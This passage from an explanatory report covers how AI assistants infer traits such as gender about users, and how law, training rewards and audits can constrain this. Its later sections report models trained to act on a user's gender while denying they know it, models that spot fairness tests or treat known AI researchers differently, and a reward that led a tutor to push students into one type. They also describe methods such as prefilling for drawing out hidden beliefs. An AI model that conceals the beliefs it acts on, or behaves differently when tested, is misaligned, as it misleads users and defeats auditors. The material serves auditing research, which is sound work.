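A general warning that an assistant may make mistakes is a weaker defense. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway after ChatGPT falsely said a man had murdered two of his children. The group argued that such a warning doesn't release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy. The complaint concerned a generated answer rather than a memory entry, but a company could hardly expect the same warning to excuse false claims that it stores and reuses.

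### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that right as a remedy for bad reasoning. They argue that European law protects the data people provide better than the conclusions companies draw from that data, although the conclusions often do more harm. They read the 2014 immigration ruling and *Nowak* to mean that even if an inference is personal data, data protection law gives people little power to challenge the assessment behind it.

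Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, but which companies use for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant to the purpose and acceptable for it;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

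The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. If an assistant inferred a user's gender from a question about knitting and then recommended a career on that basis, its developer would probably fail the second requirement, because gender is no reason to recommend nursing over engineering. The developer would fail the third requirement if the assistant counted the knitting question as evidence three times.

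Existing law already provides some of this protection. In *Mousse*, the court examined whether a company needed to personalize its messages by presumed gender, which is close to the second requirement, so the new right might add less today than it would have in 2019. The right would also not cover many everyday mistakes. For example, an assistant that wrongly uses a feminine ending in a reply about knitting has not made an important decision, even if it makes the same mistake with millions of people.

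A reliability test could also pass a well-calibrated 75 percent guess that is wrong about a quarter of the users it describes. To measure reliability, the company needs to know the true gender of enough users, which may mean collecting more data about a trait it had no need to know. Deciding which inferences are "acceptable" would also require regulators to take sides in the disagreements between Basu, Bolinger, and Enoch and Spectre.

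### What US states require

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behavior. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people are entitled to see such inferences even if the company generated them internally. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as its method, but if it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it has to show that the inference is one.

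The table compares how the two laws would probably treat the line "User is probably a woman".

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is the line covered? | Yes, by the reasoning in *Nowak* | Yes, if it is part of a profile |
| Does the company need a legal ground in advance? | Yes | No, but its use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Can the user see it? | Yes | Yes, unless it is a trade secret |
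| Can the user correct it? | Yes, if it is inaccurate for its purpose | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Can the user delete it? | Yes, on several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it | Perhaps not |

The doubt about deletion arises because the statute covers information that a company collected *from* the consumer. A company could delete the message about knitting and argue that it may keep the conclusion it drew. California also amended the act in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which makes it harder for a company to argue that only written memory counts as personal information.

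Colorado is stricter about sensitive inferences. Its privacy rules generally require consent before a company infers someone's race, religion, health, sexual orientation or citizenship from other data. The rules make an exception for people over 13 if the purpose is obvious from the context and the company deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, doesn't share them and uses them for nothing else. An assistant that infers from a recipe request that the user may have diabetes would have a good chance of qualifying if it answers and then deletes the request and the inference, but not if it saves the inference to memory.

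Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health, including by machine learning. Oregon and Delaware include a person's status as transgender or non-binary in their definitions of sensitive data, while the GDPR's list does not name it. Most of these laws, like the GDPR, give no special protection to an ordinary guess that someone is a man or a woman.

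### What may change in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* explains that the Commission was partly concerned with pseudonymized data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. Under the Commission's approach, the same data could be personal for a company able to identify the person but not for one that couldn't.

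This would have made little difference to the knitter, because his provider knows whose account the line belongs to. It could have mattered more for the "shared lessons" that Muse's agents send to Meta with names removed, and for notes about friends whom a company can't identify.

EU member states removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026. Their final negotiating position also keeps the current definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council of the EU announced that position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). New wording would clarify pseudonymization, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

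*AI* (2026), by noyb, the group that brought the Norwegian complaint, says that member states have created "massive loopholes for AI". The vote only set a negotiating position, so noyb goes too far in describing it as passing a change to the GDPR. The European Parliament also has to agree, and until it does, the existing GDPR continues to apply to what assistants infer.

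## How can a model be trained to infer with restraint?

Deleting a wrong guess from memory doesn't stop the model from making the same guess again, but changing its training might. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. How readily a model guesses about its users therefore depends partly on which answers score well.

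### What a score can reward

Suppose training rewards only right answers. A model that guesses "woman" for everyone who asks about knitting is right 75 percent of the time. It gets the same reward whether it states 55 or 100 percent confidence, so the training doesn't teach it to express doubt.

The Brier score gives it a reason. If a guess is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the average cost is

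p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its confidence honestly. For the knitting guess, the average penalty is 0.1875 for stating 75 percent, about 0.228 for 95 percent, and 0.25 for 100 percent.

The Brier score has a loophole if a developer uses it alone. A model could claim that the user was born on the moon, state a confidence of zero, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

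reward = r − (q − r)²,

where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is p², so likelier answers earn more and a deliberately false one earns nothing. Some other scoring rules would fail here. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest 50 percent guess would earn −0.19 on average, which is less than the zero for a claim the model knows to be false.

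Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions, so the model had reason to be unsure. Training that rewarded only right answers left the model with a calibration error of 0.37, and the new reward reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the model's confidence in its own reasoning. These questions were about facts, science and mathematics. Guesses about people may be harder to calibrate because developers seldom learn the right answer.

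This reward would favor accurate stereotyping even in a perfectly calibrated model, since "woman, 75 percent" is the best response to a knitting question. It also favors guessing over leaving a question open. If the scorer counts "not known" as a wrong answer, that answer scores at most zero, while a coin flip scores 0.25 and the knitting guess scores 0.56.

A developer training a model for restraint therefore also has to score whether the evidence supported the inference and whether the task needed it. To score support, the developer could follow MirageBench, in which Sun and colleagues used a judge that gave no credit for a lucky guess. To score whether the task needed the inference, the developer could compare the answer with one written without it. If *ya puedes empezar* ("you can start now") serves the user as well as *estás lista* ("you're ready", in the feminine), the task didn't require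 a guess about gender.

A fixed penalty, k, for each unneeded guess would change the average reward to p² − k. With k at 0.6, the knitting guess would earn slightly less than leaving the question open. Because the penalty is the same at every stated confidence, it wouldn't reward the model for misstating its confidence. This combined reward is a proposal, and it would work only as well as the judge that decides what a task needs.

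### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise beliefs about a user step by step. The model acts as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they prefer, but never directly states the preferences behind that choice. There are 624 possible users, each with a different combination of preferences.

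Suppose a user prefers a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100 to a four-hour nonstop flight for $750. They probably want to save money, but a simulated user who likes long flights might choose the same way. Ideally, an assistant would keep both explanations until another choice distinguishes them. The researchers' "Bayesian Assistant" does this exactly, by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely at first and applying Bayes' rule after every choice. Its recommendations were right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent for random choice.

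Most language models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 percent. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. Human volunteers in the assistant's role improved from 39 to 47 percent, but also fell far short of the ideal.

The researchers then trained three small open models to imitate example conversations. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the examples came from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, including two tasks it was not trained on. The last three columns give accuracy in the final round.

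| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, after one round (%) | Flights (%) | Hotels (%) | Online shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Oracle teaching | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Bayesian teaching | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's good guesses than from the oracle's right answers. This is probably because the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the model can't know yet, so a model that imitates the oracle has to be right without evidence. Imitating the Bayesian Assistant teaches it to give the answer the evidence supports. Examples used to train restraint should likewise go no further than the evidence. After a question about knitting, the example response should leave the user's gender open, even if the person writing the response knows it.

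The advantage was smaller with real people. When Qiu and colleagues had 500 volunteers choose flights, the untrained models did well from the first round, because most people want cheap flights. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe the models' approach as a simple heuristic, "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". But the untrained models didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices, so someone who would pay more to avoid a stop kept getting the wrong advice. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve. They consistently beat those with oracle teaching, but they beat the untrained models in only some model families.

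*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, examined what the training had changed inside them. The researchers used linear probes to read Gemma's beliefs about the user's preferences, then replaced part of the activations with a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The model responded correctly 77 percent of the time after Bayesian teaching, but only 52 percent, close to chance, after oracle teaching. The oracle-taught model also didn't fully use the information it held. When the researchers fed its decoded beliefs into the exact formula, the resulting recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 78 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model's own recommendations.

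Bayesian teaching has a practical advantage for developers. If a model's answers follow from its beliefs about the user, correcting a belief is more likely to correct the answer. Qiu and colleagues also found that models trained this way described the user's preferences more accurately when asked.

The flight task leaves out much of what makes guesses about people difficult. A user's choice of flight is direct evidence of what they want, whereas a hobby is only indirect evidence of gender. The task also has no pasted text, jokes or second person using the account. The assistant has to recommend something in every round, so it never learns from this training when to decline. A developer building a Bayesian Assistant for knitting questions would first need to know how common each hobby is in each group of users, and how the hobbies overlap.

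### Rewarding curiosity about the user

Other researchers reward a model for finding out more about its user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a teacher model on conversations with simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. After every exchange, a separate model, Gemma 7B, estimated the probability of each style. The teacher earned

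bonus = P(true style) after the exchange − P(true style) before it.

Over a whole conversation, these bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. When the researchers rewarded the level of accuracy at every turn instead of the increase, the teacher did prolong conversations.

Gemini 1.5 Pro compared conversations from the curious teacher, in pairs, with those from a teacher without the bonus. It rated the curious teacher better at personalization in 75 percent of pairs, but better in overall quality in only 40 percent. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74 percent of pairs on personalization and 57.5 percent on overall quality.

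Another version rewarded the teacher when Gemma became more certain of the student's style, whether or not Gemma was right. That teacher tried to make students fit one type, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, a student said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. An assistant trained with such a reward could keep steering a user toward remarks that confirm its guess.

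Even the accurate version rewards the assistant for learning any trait the developer chooses to include. If the list included gender, the assistant would get a bonus for discovering the gender of someone who only wanted a knitting pattern. The researchers' second task suggests a better target, the right exercise plan for each user. Only five of each simulated user's 20 attributes determine that plan. The model that tracks the user predicts the plan rather than the attributes, so a bonus based on its predictions would favor questions about an injury over questions about an irrelevant hobby. But Wan and colleagues ran this task only with a scripted assistant, which found the right plan 88 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show what a trained model would do.

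### Does rewarding an accurate profile encourage over-inference?

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model better at inferring users' preferences. Its 1,000 invented users reveal their preferences mostly in passing, for example in an email that they want the assistant to polish. The model then answers a request from one of these users, often by choosing which of four replies suits that user best. After training, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, answered 53.8 percent of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat.

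In a second version, the model read the history in up to eight pieces and rewrote a short memory after each one. It then answered from the memory alone and reached 55.2 percent. Every rewrite received the same reward, based on the final answer, so a baseless guess in the memory could earn credit because another entry had led to the right answer.

This reward does little to teach the model restraint. According to the paper, personalizing the answer to any of the questions requires a correct understanding of the user. A wrong memory entry lowers the reward only if a later question depends on it. The 2,048-token memory limit discourages clutter, but a guess such as "User is probably a woman" takes up very little space.

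The data offer some protection against stereotyping because many of the invented people have preferences that defy expectations. Before any such training, OpenAI's models got 49 percent of the preferences that fit a stereotype right, and 33 percent of those that went against one. When they had to tell other people's preferences apart from the user's own, they were right only 17.5 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues didn't publish the same breakdown for the model they trained, so its higher average score could come from closer attention to what each person wrote or from better use of stereotypes.

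*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) uses a reward with the same weakness. A model writes a summary of the user, and its reward is the probability that another model assigns to the user's actual next choice after reading the summary. A stereotype that predicts choices well is rewarded as much as a fact the user stated.

Some indirect evidence suggests that personalization and stereotyping increase together. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that listen to a user's voice. For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less when users wanted personalization. Stating the user's gender or age improved personalization but also increased stereotyping where the trait was irrelevant. The study compared existing models rather than the same model before and after training. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Jiang and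 colleagues measured over-inference before and after training, so the risk is inferred from how the rewards work, and its size is unknown.

### Training a model to ask

A model can ask the user instead of guessing, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice, despite several methods for training them. One of these methods simulates the rest of the conversation after each possible question, scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model to prefer the best one. It can also teach the model not to ask when a question wouldn't help. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward the timing and content of questions, and reports that the model completes more tasks successfully in shorter conversations.

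*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complete user profile, removes the answers step by step, and trains a model to recover them by asking questions. The model became much better at drawing out preferences. But rewarding a model for completing a profile can lead to needless questions, because the model treats a blank field for gender the same as one for sweater size.

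The burden of a question, which an earlier section called k, can be part of the reward:

value of a question = quality of the answer with the reply − quality without it − k.

If each question carries a penalty of k, a model writing a sweater pattern should still ask about chest size, because the answer improves the pattern by more than k. It shouldn't ask about gender, because the answer wouldn't change the pattern and the model would still lose k. None of these studies tested whether their training also reduced guesses about who the user is.

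### Written rules and filters

A developer can also write down principles, such as "Don't store a trait the user hasn't stated", and have a second model reward answers that follow them. For beliefs about users, this remains a proposal. *AdaMem* (2026) comes close by using a written policy to decide which facts enter memory and revising it when users give feedback, but the model's weights stay the same. *AdaMem* tests separately whether the system learns the right rule and whether it follows the rule, which matters because a good rule is useless if the model that extracts memories doesn't apply it.

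*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) measures how well a system obeys such rules. The system receives a conversation with an instruction to remember preferences about one topic and ignore the rest. The paper then measures "leaks", the share of questions on which the model still picks the option that matches a preference it should have ignored. It also checks whether the model's choice is the same as it would be without any memory. A model that avoids mentioning a preference could still fail both tests, because both depend on which option it picks.

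Filters check each candidate entry before it reaches memory. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines five signals into a score, and a learned rule decides whether to admit the entry, update an old one, or reject it as redundant or unreliable. The filter in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) learns from whether the assistant later retrieved a fact that proved useful, which is a poor guide to whether the fact is true. If "User is a woman" keeps influencing answers, the filter may learn to admit more entries like it. The filter also gets no feedback on facts it rejected, since the assistant can't retrieve them.

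*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Pan and Chen, 2026) assigns credit to each memory update separately, using some criteria that apply to all users and others adapted to the individual. Pan and Chen report consistent gains on four benchmarks. Their method could fix the problem of giving one reward for a whole series of updates, provided that the criteria test whether evidence supports each update as well as whether it is useful.

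Even a well-supported entry can mislead. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) gives the example of a user who has owned bitcoin since 2013. The entry justifies a less basic explanation if the user asks how to buy bitcoin, but if they ask what to invest in, it doesn't show that they want more bitcoin or that bitcoin would suit them. A filter therefore has to decide when the model sees an entry, and the system has to make clear what the entry does and doesn't establish, as the tagging described earlier tries to do.

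Some improvements need no training. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted memories by area of life instead of putting them all in one list. Across seven models, the best version reduced the intrusion of irrelevant memories by 8.8 percent on average. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) presents a method that neutralizes irrelevant identity details in a user's request before the model answers. This substantially reduced the effect of those details on the quality of the answers. The method covers only identities that users state, so it wouldn't stop a model from inferring that a user is a woman because she mentions knitting.

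### A training set for restraint

The evidence suggests a set of examples in which the right response depends on what the model could know:

| Case | Example | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same cue, different identities | A woman, a man and a non-binary user each ask in Spanish for a knitting pattern | The same neutral wording for all three |
| Explicit correction | Memory says "woman", and the user writes "I'm a man" | Withdraw the entry and whatever rested on it |
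| Repeated cue | The user asks about knitting for the fifth time | More confidence that they knit, hardly any more about gender |
| Someone else's details | The user pastes in a job description | No new belief about the user's career |
| Not known | "What's my gender?", when the user has mentioned only knitting | "You haven't told me" |
| Missing fact that matters | A parent asks for a dose of fever medicine | Ask for the child's weight |
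| Relevant stated fact | A wheelchair user asks for a restaurant | Check for step-free access |

Without the last two cases, the model could learn to earn a high score by ignoring its users and always answering "not known".

If three quarters of the knitters in the training set are women, a model will learn that knitting is evidence of gender. If half are women, it will learn that knitting is not evidence of gender, and will be badly calibrated when someone asks it for a probability. A developer can avoid this conflict by training estimation and restraint separately. For questions that ask for an estimate, the developer can use realistic proportions and a Bayesian teacher. For ordinary requests, the developer can use matched users and reward the model only if it treats them alike until one of them says something relevant.

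The test should use cues and languages that aren't in the training set, because a model could learn never to infer gender from knitting and still assume that everyone who asks about Linux is a man. The judge should also treat the user's request as evidence, which MirageBench's judge did not do.

### When a model hides its guess

The most likely failure is a model that stops mentioning its guesses but still acts on them. If a judge deducts points whenever an answer says "as a woman", the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the phrase and giving the same advice. GPT-5 may already do something similar. It declined to choose a job for users who stated their gender, but a sport that suggested a gender influenced its answers.

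In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Gemma 2 9B to fit its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. Ordinary training could produce the same behavior by accident if it rewards personalized answers and penalizes only explicit statements of a guess.

A developer can reduce this risk by scoring what the model does as well as what it says. Give it the same request from matched users whose messages differ only in a cue, such as the name Daniel or Daniela, and compare the answers. Since two answers to the same user also vary by chance, the penalty should be

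penalty = difference between matched users − difference between repeated answers to one user.

This removes the advantage of keeping a guess hidden, at least for the cues in the training set. The comparison also has to use requests where the cue shouldn't affect the answer. Someone who knits should get different gift suggestions from someone who plays football, but both should get the same explanation of a mortgage.

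## How can outsiders check what an assistant believes about its users?

A company can compare matched users before it releases a model, because it has the weights, the stored memories and the logs. Researchers, journalists and regulators usually have only the finished product. If they want to know whether an assistant mistakes men who knit for women, they can choose among six methods:

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss |
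|---|---|---|
| Compare conversations that differ in one cue | The product | The effects of cues nobody tried |
| Ask what the assistant assumes, directly or indirectly | The product | Beliefs that the model doesn't state |
| Read the activations with a probe | The model's weights | Traits for which nobody trained a probe |
| Have a separate judge check each claim against the evidence | The answers or memory entries, and everything the user said | Guesses that change an answer without appearing in it |
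| Study data that users donate | Exported files and the users' consent | Anything the export leaves out, and people who don't volunteer |
| Simulate a long history with planted corrections | The product with memory, and many test accounts | Errors that only real users would trigger |

A judge's own mistakes can distort the result. Suppose that 9 percent of the claims in a memory are unsupported, and that the judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will report 0.90 × 9 + 0.05 × 91, or about 12.7 percent. An auditor can correct for this by having people check a sample of the claims:

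true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

The judge also needs the user's whole history. On an account with two years of chats, a claim that looks invented may come from an old conversation, so a new account is easier to audit.

### How many conversations does a paired test need?

In a paired test, the auditor changes one cue and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the user in every test conversation asks in Spanish for help with a mortgage, and in half of them mentions knitting first. The auditor can count the answers that use a feminine form for the user, such as *lista*. Without the knitting, 10 percent of answers do, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 15 percent.

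The usual formula for the number of conversations in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means that it will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Here n = 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 680 conversations per version, or 1,360 in total. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 percent, they would need about 3,800 per version.

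Using the same requests in both versions can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose mentioning knitting makes the ending feminine in 6 percent of pairs and removes a feminine ending in 1 percent. The rise is still 5 points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it because the ending stays the same in most pairs.

Sending the same request many times helps less than it seems to. If the auditor sends each request m times and the answers to one request have a correlation of ρ, then

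effective number = number of conversations ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

With 34 requests repeated 20 times each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same request, 680 conversations provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. More repeats of those 34 requests could never raise that number above 68. New requests are needed to test whether the result holds more widely, because repeats only show how much the answers to one request vary by chance.

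The same limit applies to names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit of how models judge startup founders. Each run of a model uses 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 combinations of name, education and country. But only three women's names and three men's names represent each origin, which the paper lists as a limitation. As the title suggests, audits of models on a company's servers also become outdated when the company changes the model, so a result should include the date and the model's version.

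Testing more traits produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests ten traits, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 40 percent chance of at least one if the tests are independent and the assistant treats everyone alike. The simplest correction reduces the risk for each trait to 0.5 percent, which raises the number of conversations needed from 680 to about 1,160 per version.

An auditor needs a separate result for each language, because combining languages can hide an effect that occurs in only one. Suppose mentioning knitting raises the rate of feminine endings by 5 percentage points in Spanish and has no effect in four other languages. In the combined data the rise is only 1 point, and the auditor would need about 14,700 conversations per version to detect it. The test also has to change with the language. English has few endings that reveal the user's gender, and a name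 that suggests one group in Mexico may suggest another in the Philippines.

### When the test itself affects the result

An audit's findings can depend on which cue it uses to signal a user's demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The names and labels appeared as memory entries, such as "User name is Tyrone".

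The study measured how much each cue to a user's race changed the answer to every request, compared with no cue, and then correlated those changes between pairs of cues. The correlation averaged about 0.66 when two cues of different types signaled the same race, and about 0.98 when cues of the same type signaled different races. The changes therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signaled. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favored Black users and others favored White users. An auditor who used only names could have reported that the model treated both groups alike.

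Names also differ in ways unrelated to gender or race. A model splits text into tokens, and *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) warns that names matched for demographics may still be split differently. An auditor should therefore use many names per group and check that the effect isn't confined to names split in a particular way.

A finding of no difference is useful only if the test could have detected one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction for multiple tests. To check whether their method could detect differences, they also planted some of known size. In the rankings of emergency patients, the method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48,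 but its estimate of 0.08 for a planted difference of 0.10 could have been due to chance. The audit therefore makes large differences unlikely but does not rule out small ones.

The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, about as large an effect as that of any name. Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false result when rewording the instructions seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind. The two groups had different applications in that part of the test, and the gap almost disappeared once the researchers compared matching applications.

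Models can also detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications side by side, the models ranked the applications equally every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models labeled it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Someone auditing an assistant should therefore put the two versions of a request in separate accounts and use requests that people really make.

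The account an auditor uses may also affect the results. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a known AI researcher, for example by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Some software shows the model the user's email address, so a researcher who logs in with a university address may get different answers from other users.

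### Why the assistant's own account is weak evidence

The simplest test is to ask the assistant, "Am I a man or a woman?" But the question can produce a guess the model would not otherwise have made. In tests by Panda and colleagues, several models named a gender for nearly every neutral question when the prompt pushed them to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran found the same problem when they gave models a list of possible purposes for a request. The models chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised tests, but also for 74 percent of requests that compared no demographic groups. Without the list, they mentioned fairness in only 2 percent of cases.

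A refusal to guess is equally hard to interpret. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess in Panda and colleagues' tests, yet in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment, the sport recorded in its memory affected which jobs it recommended. Asking a model to review its own answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the self-reports that Sun and colleagues collected didn't indicate which models made the fewest unsupported claims.

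Indirect questions avoid some of these refusals. The auditor can ask for a story about the user's weekend, or for a film with a hero like the user, and see which pronouns the assistant chooses. But the model has to write about someone, and it may choose a woman without having any view about the user's gender. So the auditor has to compare these stories with ones written for accounts that never mentioned knitting.

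Cywiński and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B models to use the user's gender but deny knowing it, then compared ways of drawing out that hidden knowledge. The training data included 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman in one version and a man in the other. After training, when the models had to choose between two answers and the right one depended on the user's gender, they did about as well as the original model did when it was told the gender.

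A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then had to guess the hidden gender with the help of one method at a time. It was right more than 90 percent of the time with either of two methods:

- Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue.
- In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The training had taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

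Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. When a model refuses a direct question, it may not need to process the secret, so the activations contain it only some of the time. One method sometimes returned words for both genders. Adding random noise to the activations and showing the model many examples of assistants revealing secrets helped little.

These results show that a denial isn't evidence of ignorance, but the methods may work less well on a real assistant. The trained models held one fixed belief about every user, while an assistant's guess depends on the conversation. The guessing model was also told that the secret was about gender, and it had only two options. A model prefilled with "The user is a" will continue the sentence even if it has no belief about the user, so an auditor would have to show that "woman" becomes more likely after a mention of knitting.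 Most chat products also don't let users write the start of the assistant's answer, so the auditor needs a programming interface that does.

### Reading beliefs from activations

An auditor with the model's weights can look for a belief without asking about it. But a probe can score well simply because the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a simple program that reads only the input text:

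share explained by the model = (probe score − text score) ÷ (best possible score − text score).

Garg compared the probes behind the 2024 dashboard that let users see and change a model's picture of them with a program that counted short sequences in the conversations. The probes had identified users' traits with 94 to 98 percent accuracy and the program reached 92 to 98 percent, so the scores alone don't show that the model had formed a belief. They don't rule it out either, because the conversations came from role play designed to reveal the trait. The dashboard's steering experiments are better evidence of a belief, because steering changed the model's answers.

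Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate the beliefs that a model uses. Their method has three steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for example about gender or income.
2. The method compresses the activations from that conversation into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model, which gets the questions but not the conversation.
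3. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

The researchers could then test whether changing the 128 numbers changed the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the numbers toward a different trait changed answers about that trait 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering. Pushing the numbers also changed answers about other traits 37 percent of the time, so the method doesn't separate traits cleanly.

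Holmov and colleagues also tested probes like those Neplenbroek and colleagues used, which are trained on messages with explicit cues about a user's traits. These probes had an average F1 score of at least 0.98 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7. Auditors who use probes trained on explicit cues to study real chats could therefore misread most of what they are looking for.

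Part of that fall may come from a change in what the probe had to predict. In the natural conversations, it had to predict the model's multiple-choice answer. The question about gender offered "male", "female" and "non-binary" but not "unknown", so the model had to choose one even when the chat contained no clue. This forced choice may explain why the average user came out as male, European and middle-income in all three models tested, though with limited confidence.

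Other tools let auditors ask questions in plain language about a model's activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder that recovered a model's beliefs about its user better than asking the model directly did. The decoder also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited those beliefs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, which an auditor can inspect, and then answers questions from that list. Anthropic's activation oracles have recovered a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

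These decoders are language models, so they could add stereotypes of their own. An auditor can check for this by giving them activations from conversations with no cue about the user. All these tools need the model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on open models or with the company's help.

### What does a model associate with your name?

A model may also have learned something about a person before they first use it. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check this. A participant enters their full name and chooses features such as eye color or native language. The tool then sends the model sentences with an unfinished last word, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks for the complete word. It varies the wording and the letters, counts which answers come up most, and compares them with the answers it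 gets when "This person" replaces the name.

In two studies, 303 people from 19 EU countries tried the tool with GPT-4o. For 11 of the 50 features, the model was right at least 60 percent of the time. It was right about gender for 94 percent of the people who checked it, about sexual orientation for 83 percent and about eye color for 74 percent. Its average accuracy across all the features people selected was 45 percent.

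These figures don't show that GPT-4o knew the participants. Answering "heterosexual" for everyone might also score about 83 percent. The letters the tool supplied included the first two of the correct answer, which may have helped the model. The comparison with "This person" should correct for some of that. The researchers point out that the model was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are common in northern Europe, and a name can suggest that a person comes from there.

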